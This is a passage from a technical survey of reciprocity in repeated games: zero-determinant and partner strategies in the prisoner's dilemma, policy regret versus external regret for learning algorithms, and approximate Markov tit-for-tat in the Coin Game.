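All three reward cooperation, but tit-for-tat rewards it most. A zero-determinant strategy can also remove the incentive to cooperate. A player that cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 holds the partner's average at 2, whatever the partner learns to do. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the partner's average anywhere between P and R in this way, but cannot fix its own.

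### What an adapting partner does

When χ is at least 1, any change that raises the partner's average payoff also raises the committed player's. But a partner that improves its strategy in small steps might still stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers its payoff although a large one would raise it. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortionate strategy at χ = 5. The partner climbed towards higher payoffs along ten different routes and reached the maximum every time, with 1.59 for itself and 3.94 for the committed player. They conjectured that such a route always exists.

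Chen and Zinger (2014) proved a stronger result in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Against any fixed zero-determinant strategy with χ of at least 1, every path the partner's adaptation can take leads to the maximum payoff. The partner eventually cooperates after mutual cooperation. If the committed player sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, the partner also cooperates after those defections. The partner's strategy may still call for defection in other situations, but those no longer arise.

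Chen and Zinger prove this by examining how the partner's average payoff changes as it raises each of its own four probabilities of cooperating. Each of these derivatives, multiplied by a positive quantity, splits into factors that are linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such factors take their extreme values where all three probabilities are 0 or 1, so Chen and Zinger only had to check eight combinations for each derivative. They found no negative values, so more cooperation never hurts the partner, and there is no local peak where its learning could stop. This can fail against other strategies, and they give an example in which extra cooperation by one player lowers both players' averages.

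The theorem requires T + S > 2P as well as 2R > T + S. The first condition matters when a partner always defects against tit-for-tat. If the partner cooperates once, its payoff falls by P − S = 1 in that round and rises by T − P = 4 in the next, when the tit-for-tat player cooperates and the partner defects again. The partner therefore first improves its payoff by cooperating occasionally to exploit the response. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, cooperating once lowers the partner's payoff by 3 and then raises it by only 2. Permanent defection is then a local optimum, even though steady cooperation would earn the partner 4 per round instead of 3.

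The partner must also keep adjusting its strategy until it can't improve any further, and each step must raise its actual average payoff. A policy-gradient learner that estimates payoffs from a limited number of games meets the second condition only approximately. Chen and Zinger's result is still much stronger than the payoff-difference bound, because it covers how the partner gets to the maximum as well as where the maximum is.

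### Partner strategies

Cooperation doesn't require a strategy to enforce an exact relation between the players' average payoffs. Akin asked which memory-one strategies prevent the other player from averaging more than R, and let that player average R only if both players do. He called these strategies good. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals? Strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, call them partner strategies, and contrast them with competitive or rival strategies, whose user never averages less than the other player.

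Akin's condition follows from the equation for the long-run shares. A good strategy must have p₁ = 1, since otherwise mutual cooperation would not last. The equation then gives

(1 − p₂)w₂ = p₃w₃ + p₄w₄.

The other player's average exceeds R only if its gains in the rounds where it alone defects, (T − R)w₂, outweigh its losses elsewhere, (R − S)w₃ + (R − P)w₄. Substituting for w₂ shows that this can never happen, and that the other player falls short of R unless both always cooperate, when

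(T − R)p₃ < (R − S)(1 − p₂) and (T − R)p₄ < (R − P)(1 − p₂).

At the payoffs used here, these conditions become 2p₃ < 3(1 − p₂) and p₄ < 1 − p₂. Tit-for-tat satisfies both, as does generous tit-for-tat if it forgives fewer than one in three defections. Pavlov just fails the second, because a player who always defects against it alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, which average exactly 3.

Without discounting or mistakes, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival strategy. Generous zero-determinant strategies are only partners, and extortionate ones are only rivals.

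Like the payoff-difference bound, Akin's condition identifies the best outcome without showing that a learner will reach it. Grim trigger also satisfies the condition, but a learner that starts by always defecting and changes its behaviour in small steps never learns to cooperate with it, because cooperating after mutual defection only lowers the learner's payoff from 1 to 0. Tit-for-tat and the generous zero-determinant strategies avoid this problem.

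### Discounting and expectation-enforcing strategies

Tit-for-tat equalises the two players' average payoffs only if all rounds count equally. With discounting, the partner gains from exploiting first, because the tit-for-tat player earns 5 in return only a round later, when it is worth 5γ. The partner's discounted average exceeds the tit-for-tat player's by 5(1 − γ) times the discounted share of rounds in which the partner defects. At γ = 0.6, a partner that alternates, defecting first, averages 3.125 and the tit-for-tat player averages 1.875. The partner's average can therefore exceed R, so an impatient learner can prefer alternation to mutual cooperation.

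*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) works out exactly which relations a player can enforce when future payoffs are discounted. The committed player can choose any function of the two players' actions in a round, and the paper shows when that player can keep the function's expected discounted total at zero, whatever the partner does. The function can be a linear combination of the payoffs, as in a zero-determinant strategy, but it doesn't have to be. Individual games can deviate from the enforced relation because it holds only in expectation, whereas tit-for-tat's bound of T − S holds in every game.

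Their proof generalises the count of unanswered defections. They assign a number, called an enforcement potential, to each of the committed player's actions, including random mixtures. They design the strategy so that each round's departure from the target equals the current potential minus γ times the next one, apart from a constant set by the first move. Everything cancels when the rounds are added up. For tit-for-tat without discounting, the potential is 0 for cooperating and S − T for defecting.

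A player can enforce a relation for some γ, or at least in the undiscounted limit, if and only if it has one way of acting that keeps the function at or above zero whatever the partner does, and another that keeps it at or below zero. The player can then enforce the relation by mixing the two, and needs to remember only the partner's last action and the probabilities with which it chose its own last action. A longer memory doesn't make any other relation enforceable.

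Dimou and McAvoy also calculate how patient the players must be. For the relation u − κ = χ(v − κ), with χ above 1 and κ between P and R, their formula at the payoffs used here becomes

γ ≥ 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1).

The minimum discount factor is 7/9 for χ = 2 and 9/13 for χ = 3, and it falls towards 1/2 as χ grows. It rises to 1 as χ approaches 1, so no strategy, however complex, can enforce equal payoffs in a discounted prisoner's dilemma. The same thresholds apply to extortionate and generous strategies.

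Cooperation can still be the partner's best reply when the player cannot enforce equal payoffs. An enforceable generous strategy makes R the partner's highest possible average payoff, because if the partner averaged more than R, the committed player would too, and their averages cannot sum to more than 2R. Akin's calculation also works with discounted shares of rounds. It gives a threshold for γ of 2/3 for tit-for-tat, matching the two-state decision problem, and about 0.74 for generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. Tit-for-tat therefore supports cooperation at a lower γ than the generous strategy with χ = 2 needs to enforce its payoff relation.

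A player can also enforce an inequality between the two players' average payoffs instead of an exact relation. In one example with γ = 0.95, Dimou and McAvoy relax a generous relation with χ = 2 so that the possible pairs of average payoffs fill an area rather than a line. A selfish partner still does best by moving to mutual cooperation.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends Chen and Zinger's result to discounted games too, for every γ at which the committed player's strategy exists (γ > 1/2 at these payoffs). With discounting, the first move affects the average payoffs, and at some points on the route the partner gains by cooperating less in the first round. Once the partner has raised its later cooperation far enough, cooperating in the first round also raises its payoff, and every route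 ends with the partner cooperating in that round.

### Mistakes and refusals

The payoff-difference bound holds for any sequence of actions by the partner, including mistakes, but mistakes by the tit-for-tat player weaken it. If that player chooses the wrong action with probability e, it sometimes fails to punish a defection and sometimes retaliates against cooperation. A partner that always defects then gets 5e more per round than the tit-for-tat player, and one that always cooperates gets 5e less. At e = 0.05, the expected gap grows by 0.25 every round instead of stopping at 5. Dimou and McAvoy assume that players observe actions perfectly and leave open how noise affects their wider class of strategies.

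Remembering more rounds can help a strategy cope with mistakes. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of deterministic strategies that remember three rounds, in games without discounting. A tiny fraction are "friendly rivals". Two players who both use one return to cooperation after a mistake, and a player who uses one never averages a lower payoff than an opponent who tries to exploit it. Tit-for-tat protects its user just as well when no one makes mistakes, but it does not reliably restore cooperation after a mistake.

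Another weakness of extortion is that it works only on a partner that takes the committed player's strategy as given. Press and Dyson compare the situation of a partner that reasons about the other player to an ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Against the extortionate strategy with χ = 3, a partner that always defects lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If this persuades the extortioner to switch to tit-for-tat, the partner can cooperate and average 3 instead of 1.91. If the extortioner never adjusts, the partner loses 0.91 per round and gains nothing by refusing. Tit-for-tat offers equal terms, so a partner doesn't have this reason to refuse cooperation.

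Two extortioners also do badly together. If both use χ = 3, each player's gain over P must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Consistent with this, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) found that coercive zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones when players in a population copy whatever succeeds. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports that extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, since extortioners then need not meet each other. Generous strategies don't have this problem, and *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that they can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant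 strategy in all but the smallest populations.

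## No-regret learners and why the usual benchmark misses reciprocity

Cooperating is the most profitable reply to tit-for-tat in the long run, but a large family of learning algorithms, called no-regret algorithms, ends up defecting against it. Computer scientists design these algorithms to do well against any sequence of events, including one that an opponent picks. Regret is the difference between what a simple alternative would have earned and what the learner earned. Calculating it requires an assumption about how the partner would have behaved under the alternative.

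### External regret

The usual measure, external regret, is the most the learner could have earned by playing one action in every round, minus what it actually earned. This calculation assumes that the partner would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. A learner has no external regret if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the game gets longer.

Suppose a learner defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its partner cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so the learner's external regret is zero. A learner that always cooperates earns 300. But its partner cooperated 100 times, and always defecting against those moves would have earned 500, so this learner has an external regret of 200.

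| Learner's play against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Payoff | Always defecting against the same partner moves | External regret | Always cooperating, with the partner responding | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 250 | 300 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

External regret ranks the three in exactly the reverse order of their payoffs. (The last two columns use a different measure, explained below.)

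In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best action against a fixed list of moves. Each time the learner cooperates, it therefore adds 2 to its external regret if the partner cooperated and 1 if the partner defected, while defecting adds nothing. So whatever the partner does, a learner has no external regret if and only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates falls to zero.

EXP3 is a standard algorithm for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 5, its external regret over a million rounds is at most about 15,600, according to published bounds. It therefore cooperates in no more than 1.6% of those rounds on average, even if its partner plays tit-for-tat.

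If both players minimise external regret, they end up at mutual defection and average 1 each. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, explain this using coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of actions from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the other's behaviour stayed the same. The average play of learners with no external regret approaches the set of such equilibria, and in the prisoner's dilemma mutual defection is the only one. The discount factor doesn't enter the calculation, so the result is the same however patient the players are.

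### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the partner reacts to the learner's real moves while the learner is scored as if it had played different ones. They add that an algorithm can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad instead of earning more. Permanent defection against tit-for-tat does this, because tit-for-tat defects in return, and cooperating against those defections would have earned nothing.

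Their alternative, policy regret, accounts for the partner's response. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the learner's payoff in round t after it has played a₁ to aₜ and the partner has reacted. External regret compares this payoff with uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), where only the current action changes. Policy regret compares it with uₜ(a, …, a), where the learner has played a from the start. The two measures agree if the partner ignores the learner's actions, but they differ sharply against tit-for-tat. The learner that defected for 100 rounds has a policy regret of 196, because it earned 104 and would have earned 300 by cooperating throughout.

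In its basic form, policy regret compares the learner only with constant actions. This is enough against tit-for-tat, since no reply earns more than R per round in the long run. Against a more lenient partner that defects only after two defections in a row, however, a learner that always cooperates has no policy regret, even though it averages 3 per round and could average 4 by alternating between cooperation and defection.

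### Partners that never forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every partner. Any algorithm plays some action in the first round with a positive probability p. They construct an opponent that imposes the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner loses p per round on average, and it would have lost nothing by playing any other action throughout. Its external regret is zero, because after the first round its current action doesn't affect its loss.

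In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger creates the same difficulty, because a learner can distinguish it from an unconditional cooperator only by defecting. Let p be the probability that a given learner ever defects against a partner that has always cooperated.

- If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the learner could have earned 5 per round by always defecting. With probability 1 − p it never defects and earns 3, so its long-run policy regret is at least 2(1 − p) per round.
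- If the partner plays grim trigger, the learner could have earned 3 per round by always cooperating. With probability p it defects at some point and earns at most 1 per round from then on, so its long-run policy regret is at least 2p per round.

One of these is always at least 1, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari measure memory by how many of the learner's own past actions can affect its current payoff. Grim trigger has a long memory on this measure, even though it is a memory-one strategy, meaning that it looks back only one round. Once the learner defects, grim trigger defects in the next round, and then keeps defecting because it defected the round before. Pavlov's next action also depends on its own last one, so the learner's early actions can continue to matter. Without mistakes, Pavlov defects exactly when the learner has defected an odd number of times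 so far. Tit-for-tat ignores its own past actions, so only the learner's current and previous actions affect the learner's payoff, which gives it a memory of one round. The same is true of generous tit-for-tat for expected payoffs.

### Batching

A learner can achieve low policy regret against partners that remember at most m of its past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one that does this. They divide the game into batches of b rounds, where b is greater than m. The algorithm picks an action at the start of each batch, and the learner plays it throughout. The algorithm then receives the batch's average payoff as if it came from a single round.

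Once m rounds of a batch have passed, the partner remembers nothing but the current action. From then on, the learner's payoff is the same as if it had played that action since the start of the game. Only the first m rounds of each batch can mislead it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with R(J) as the original algorithm's bound on external regret over J rounds, the policy regret over n rounds is at most

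b·R(n/b) + nm/b + b.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over n/b decisions, each lasting b rounds. The second covers the misleading rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best batch length gives a policy regret that grows like n^(1/(2−q)). EXP3 has q = 1/2, so its batched version has a policy regret of order n^(2/3). The learner does not need to know m, although the bound increases with m.

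For a million rounds against tit-for-tat, the recommended batch length is 47, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 2.79. Each defection against tit-for-tat lowers the learner's total payoff by at least 1 point, so the learner must cooperate in at least about 79% of rounds. Without batches, the same algorithm cooperates with tit-for-tat in at most 1.6% of rounds. However, the guarantee is only useful in long games. For a thousand rounds, the bound on policy regret is 2.1 per round, which is more than a learner can lose by always defecting.

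A Q-learner needs a record of its own last action to learn the value of cooperating with tit-for-tat. The batched learner keeps no such record, but it repeats each action, so its average payoff reflects the partner's response.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether a better rate was possible. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres settled this in 2014 for learners that see only their own payoffs, proving that policy regret of order n^(2/3) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the past matters only through a cost for switching actions. Tit-for-tat is not necessarily such a worst case, so a learner facing it may do better.

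*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the idea from single actions to policies that each cover a whole episode of a game with a changing state. The partner responds to the learner's last m policies, so its response settles once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy under that settled response.

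### Following a strategy long enough to see the reaction

The idea of repeating a choice until the partner has reacted predates the term "policy regret". *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) presented an algorithm that can induce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier algorithms of its type converged to defection. The learner chooses among "experts", strategies that recommend an action after each history of play. These can be rules such as tit-for-tat or alternation, not just constant actions.

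De Farias and Megiddo later analysed a more general version in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*. The learner divides play into phases and follows one expert throughout each. It usually chooses the expert with the highest average payoff so far, but with some probability it chooses one at random. The more often the learner has followed an expert, the longer that expert's next phase lasts.

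Phases must last several rounds, because defection can look better than cooperation when they are short. Suppose the learner faces tit-for-tat and has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, with phases of L rounds. A cooperative phase that follows defection begins with a payoff of 0 and averages 3 − 3/L per round. A defecting phase that follows cooperation begins with a payoff of 5 and averages 1 + 4/L. With L = 3, defection can average 2.33 against 2 for cooperation. From L = 4 onwards, even the worst cooperative phase averages more than the best defecting phase.

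De Farias and Megiddo define an expert's value as the long-run average payoff it can secure after any history of play. If the learner keeps exploring, but in a vanishing share of phases, then with probability 1 its long-run average payoff is at least the value of the best expert. The number of phases their bound requires grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks if the learner explores with probability 1/i in phase i, but only polynomially if that probability falls more slowly, for example as 1/√i.

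Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative expert has a value of 3, because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after one round of cooperation, whatever the learner did earlier. Against grim trigger, its value is 0, because cooperation earns nothing once the learner has defected. The expert that always defects has a value of 1, so against grim trigger the theorem guarantees only the payoff from mutual defection. The theorem avoids the impossibility result by not counting what the learner lost through an irreversible mistake.

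### When both players have low policy regret

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In their example, the learner earns 1/2 per round while it keeps repeating an action. If it switches, it earns 1 in that round, but then nothing until its last two actions match again. Repeating one action throughout gives low policy regret but high external regret, and every sequence of actions with low external regret earns almost nothing.

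The two kinds of regret conflict in the same way when a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. A learner with no external regret almost never cooperates, so its payoff averages 1 per round and its policy regret is 2 per round. A learner with no policy regret almost always cooperates, so its external regret is 2 per round.

The clash disappears if both players use "stable" no-regret algorithms, whose probabilities of choosing each action hardly change when the partner's last few moves change. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that EXP3 is stable. So is multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. Their definition of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m actions before each round, for a fixed m. If the partner barely reacts to those actions, including its reaction in the comparison makes little difference,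 so low external regret implies low policy regret. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma therefore reach mutual defection with no policy regret either. Policy regret favours cooperation only if the partner reciprocates quickly, and these algorithms adjust too slowly to do so. Tit-for-tat is as unstable as a strategy can be, since changing one of the learner's moves reverses tit-for-tat's next action.

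Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also describe how players with no policy regret end up in a policy equilibrium. In a policy equilibrium, each player has a rule, possibly chosen at random, for responding to the other's recent actions, and the rules together generate a long-run pattern of play. Neither player would gain by switching to a constant action, given how the other's rule would respond. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate are in policy equilibrium, because each earns 3 and would earn 1 after switching to permanent defection. Two players who always defect are also in policy equilibrium.

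The play of two learners with no policy regret converges to the set of policy equilibria. This set contains every coarse correlated equilibrium and, in some games, other outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include mutual cooperation, which is ruled out when learners have no external regret. But convergence to the set doesn't guarantee that the learners settle on one equilibrium, or determine which one they reach if they do.

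Liu and colleagues propose a more demanding measure, Repeated Policy Regret, whose alternatives can depend on the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players also do well by this measure. With this section's payoffs, which are five times those in the paper's worked example, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points however long the game lasts.

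They also prove that no learner can keep this regret low without limits on both the alternatives and the partner's memory. An opponent that looks back only one round can still defeat the learner by storing information in its own actions, as grim trigger does. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past fades. For two players, one of their algorithms requires that no change in the history alter the probability of any action by a factor of more than 8/7. Tit-for-tat would have to make mistakes in at least 7/15 of rounds to meet this condition, which would leave almost no reciprocity. Another algorithm covers a tit-for-tat player with any fixed, positive rate of mistakes, but it uses the partner's full strategy in each round, not just the action taken.

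Mutual defection also passes this stricter test, since no strategy beats defection against a partner that always defects. Liu and colleagues report experiments on the stag hunt in which minimising a simplified version of their regret measure led players to the better outcome more often. But in that game, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium when the players meet only once.

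## Tit-for-tat in games where cooperation is a whole course of action

Copying a partner's last move works only if that move has the same kind of effect every time. In the prisoner's dilemma it does, because defecting always harms the other player. In many other situations, an action can be harmless at one moment and harmful the next, and cooperating takes a long series of actions. Theorists describe such situations as Markov games, in which the players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state.

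A common test case is the Coin Game. A red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear at random, and they can only move up, down, left or right. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If the blue player moves left onto a red coin, the red player cannot retaliate simply by moving left too. Players can reciprocate only by taking each other's coins or leaving them alone, and either requires a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

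Garrido-Merchán points out that the dilemma in such a game lies in the choice between whole policies, not in any single state. Researchers therefore have to measure it by training cooperative and selfish policies, letting them play each other and tabulating the average payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for the Coin Game. Over 1,000 steps, two cooperative agents earned 69 points each (R) and two selfish agents earned 2 each (P). When a selfish agent met a cooperative one, the selfish agent earned 108 (T) and the cooperative agent earned −56 (S). These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

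### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Ordinary policy-gradient learners that train against each other almost always learn to defect, even in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore use learning only to produce the two policies, and write the rule for switching between them by hand. They call the result approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

The agent prepares by playing against a copy of itself in two separate training runs. In one run, each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces a cooperative policy. One controller could choose both players' actions in this run, so it is effectively a single-player problem and the usual convergence results apply. In the other run, each copy receives only its own reward, which produces a defecting policy. This run is not guaranteed to converge, because both copies are learning at once. If it does converge, each copy's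 policy is a best reply to the other's.

In the actual game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and assesses every action its partner takes. Let Q(s, a) be the partner's value of taking action a in state s if both players follow the cooperative policies from then on. If the cooperative policy calls for action a* and the partner takes a instead, the partner gains

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*).

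This figure includes later effects, such as ending up further from the next coin. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total exceeds a set tolerance, the agent follows the defecting policy for k steps, then clears the total and cooperates again. It chooses the smallest k for which the partner's loss from the punishment exceeds the total times a safety factor c. To estimate that loss, it simulates k steps of mutual defection followed by cooperation, and compares the partner's payoff with the payoff from cooperating immediately.

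The agent often can't tell from the state of the game who misbehaved earlier, and adding the full history to the state would make the number of possible states grow exponentially. Instead, the agent remembers only two numbers, the accumulated gain and the remaining steps of punishment. It also needs to see its partner's actions and know its partner's rewards.

Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, the approximate version resumes cooperation even if its partner defected throughout the punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich also describe an idealised version that, like tit-for-tat, extends the punishment if the partner defects during it. This version requires many more value estimates, and it can make a partner lose more by returning to cooperation than it would gain. In one of their examples, the reward for mutual cooperation halves every round, while a player who cooperates with a defector always loses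 10. All future cooperation is worth at most 2, so after a round of mutual defection no partner would accept a loss of 10 to restore it.

### The theorem

Suppose the agent's estimates are exact and its tolerance is zero. Let d* be the most a partner can gain from a single deviation in any state. The theorem makes three assumptions.

- Cooperative policies are interchangeable. If two pairs of policies both maximise the sum of payoffs, so does a pair that takes one player's policy from each. This holds automatically if only one pair maximises the sum.
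- Defecting is a best reply during punishment. If the agent defects for k steps and then cooperates, the partner can do no better than to defect for those k steps and then cooperate, whatever k is and whatever state the punishment starts in.
- Cooperation is worth enough everywhere. In every state, permanent mutual cooperation is worth more to the partner than permanent mutual defection, by a margin greater than d*/γ.

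Under these assumptions, the partner's best reply is to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating and defect whenever the agent is punishing. The agent starts by cooperating, so a partner that plays this best reply never triggers a punishment.

To prove that a plan is optimal in a discounted game, it is enough to show that a player never gains by departing from it once and then returning to it. During a punishment, this follows from the assumption about best replies. Suppose instead that the partner deviates while the agent is cooperating, for a gain of d. The punishment starts one step later, so a loss of L, measured when the punishment starts, is worth only γL at the moment of the deviation. The punishment therefore deters the partner if L is greater than d/γ. As the punishment length k grows, discounting makes the eventual return to cooperation matter less, and L approaches the full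 difference in value between permanent cooperation and permanent defection. By assumption, that difference exceeds d*/γ in every state, so some finite k is enough.

The agent measures the loss from the start of the punishment, so the safety factor c must be at least 1/γ. Lerer and Peysakhovich require only a factor above 1, but their experiments used a factor of 4 with γ = 0.98, well above the minimum of about 1.02.

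The prisoner's dilemma has only one state, which makes the theorem easy to check. A defection gains 2 if cooperation resumes immediately, so d* = 2. Permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − γ) more than permanent defection, so the condition is 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ. This simplifies to γ > 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger. At γ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 to the partner, and the loss has to exceed 2/0.6 = 3.33.

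| Rounds of punishment | Partner's loss when the punishment starts | Partner's total from defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 7.15 |

Three rounds are enough, although ordinary tit-for-tat fails at this discount factor. The table also shows why the safety factor matters. If it were only slightly above 1, the agent would stop at two rounds, since 3.2 is more than 2, and defecting would still be worthwhile.

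Of the three assumptions, the one about the value of cooperation excludes the most games. It fails if a single deviation can do irreversible damage, such as destroying a resource that both players depend on. Cooperation and defection are then worth the same, so the agent can no longer deter defection by threatening to punish it. The assumption also fails near the end of a game whose last round is known. In other games it is stricter than the proof requires, because it compares the largest gain from deviating in any state with the smallest difference in value between cooperation and defection in any state. The proof only requires each gain to be smaller than the discounted difference in the state that follows it.

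The theorem describes the best reply of a partner that understands the agent's rule, not how two such agents behave together. Lerer and Peysakhovich expect two such agents to fall into cycles of retaliation less often than two tit-for-tat players do, but cycles remain possible. Suppose two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.6, with no tolerance, and one defects by accident. The other punishes for three rounds. The first agent is still cooperating when the punishment begins, so it treats the punishment as an offence and starts its own, which ends one round later. That extra round of defection sets off another punishment, and the pair repeats a four-round cycle in which each averages 1.75 per round. Two tit-for-tat players who alternate after an accident average 2.5.

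### The Coin Game experiments

In the Coin Game, learned estimates replace the exact values that the theorem assumes. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of cooperative policies and 100 pairs of selfish ones. They then ran a tournament with 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies, drawing policies at random from this pool so that agents could face partners they had not trained with. The tit-for-tat agent had a tolerance of 1 point.

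Three numbers summarise each strategy's performance. Its self-play payoff is what it earns against a copy of itself. Its safety is what it earns against a selfish agent, minus what a selfish agent would earn in its place. The incentive to cooperate is how much more a partner earns against it by cooperating than by being selfish.

| Strategy | Self-play payoff | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
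| Always follow the cooperative policy | 69 | −58 | −39 |
| Always follow the selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The tit-for-tat agent is the only one whose partner earns more by cooperating (66) than by being selfish (33). This modestly lowers the agent's own score in self-play. But it is less good at protecting itself. A selfish partner earns 33 against it and only 2 against another selfish agent, because the tit-for-tat agent goes back to cooperating after every punishment and the partner exploits it again.

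Under strict grim trigger, an agent defects forever once its partner takes any action that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two such agents earned only 2 each, the same as two selfish agents, because separately trained cooperative policies differ in small ways and any difference in their actions triggers permanent defection. A milder form, which ignores small gains by the partner but defects forever after a large one, earned 48 in self-play.

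Lerer and Peysakhovich then tested whether a learner would discover that cooperating earns more reward. They fixed one player's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it, repeating the experiment 20 times. Learners took all the coins when the fixed player was selfish, exploited it when it always cooperated, and learned to cooperate when it was the tit-for-tat agent.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning cannot explain this result. The learners used policy gradients and neural networks, and they observed only the positions of the players and coins, not the agent's record of past gains or the number of punishment steps left. The same board could therefore lead the agent to cooperate or to punish, so the game as the learners observed it was not a Markov decision process.

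### Later work on the same design

These experiments are at least eight years old. Researchers have since examined what happens when the players disagree about what counts as cooperation, and have tried to reduce how much the agent needs to know in advance.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study games in which players can cooperate in different ways that are not interchangeable. In their simplest example, two players choose between options B and S and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, and if both choose S they get 2 and 2. B gives the higher total, while S gives the worse-off player more. An agent trained to maximise the total will keep choosing B. If its partner was trained to avoid inequality and keeps choosing S, both get nothing in every round, although each is trying to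 cooperate. The tit-for-tat agent doesn't treat the mismatch as defection, but it has no way to resolve it. In a modified Coin Game, it did punish a partner for following a different but impartial idea of fairness.

Their remedy is to give the agent several definitions of cooperation. If the partner seems to follow a different definition from that set, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no definition in common. However, a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. In the example, a flexible player who would get 4 from B gets 2 if the other player accepts only S. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding deadlock and avoiding exploitation as fundamental.

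Another option is to choose a better definition of cooperation for everyone. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising the total payoff can leave one player with very little. They replace the total with proportional fairness, which uses the logarithms of the players' payoffs, so a point counts for more when it goes to the player who has less. This makes the cooperative outcome more equal, but both players still need to adopt the same definition.

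The original agent learns its policies before the game starts, whereas the agents in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) learn to cooperate and retaliate while they play. The games are symmetric and restart repeatedly, and the players take turns in the more favourable role so that they share the highest total payoff equally. After a deviation, the others hold the deviator to its minmax payoff for K whole games, where K is the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one game of punishment, rounded up. If each game is one round of the prisoner's dilemma, K is 2/2 = 1. Defecting and then being punished once earns 5 + 1, the same as the 3 + 3 from cooperating twice, so a partner that doesn't discount has no strict preference for cooperating. The agents also have to observe everyone's actions and rewards, and communicate so that nobody mistakes exploration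 for defection.

*Towards cooperation in learning games* applies tit-for-tat to the learning process. Each agent follows a schedule for learning to cooperate, and punishes its partner if the partner seems to be learning something else. An agent usually can't see its partner's whole policy, so it has to use the partner's behaviour to infer what the partner is learning.

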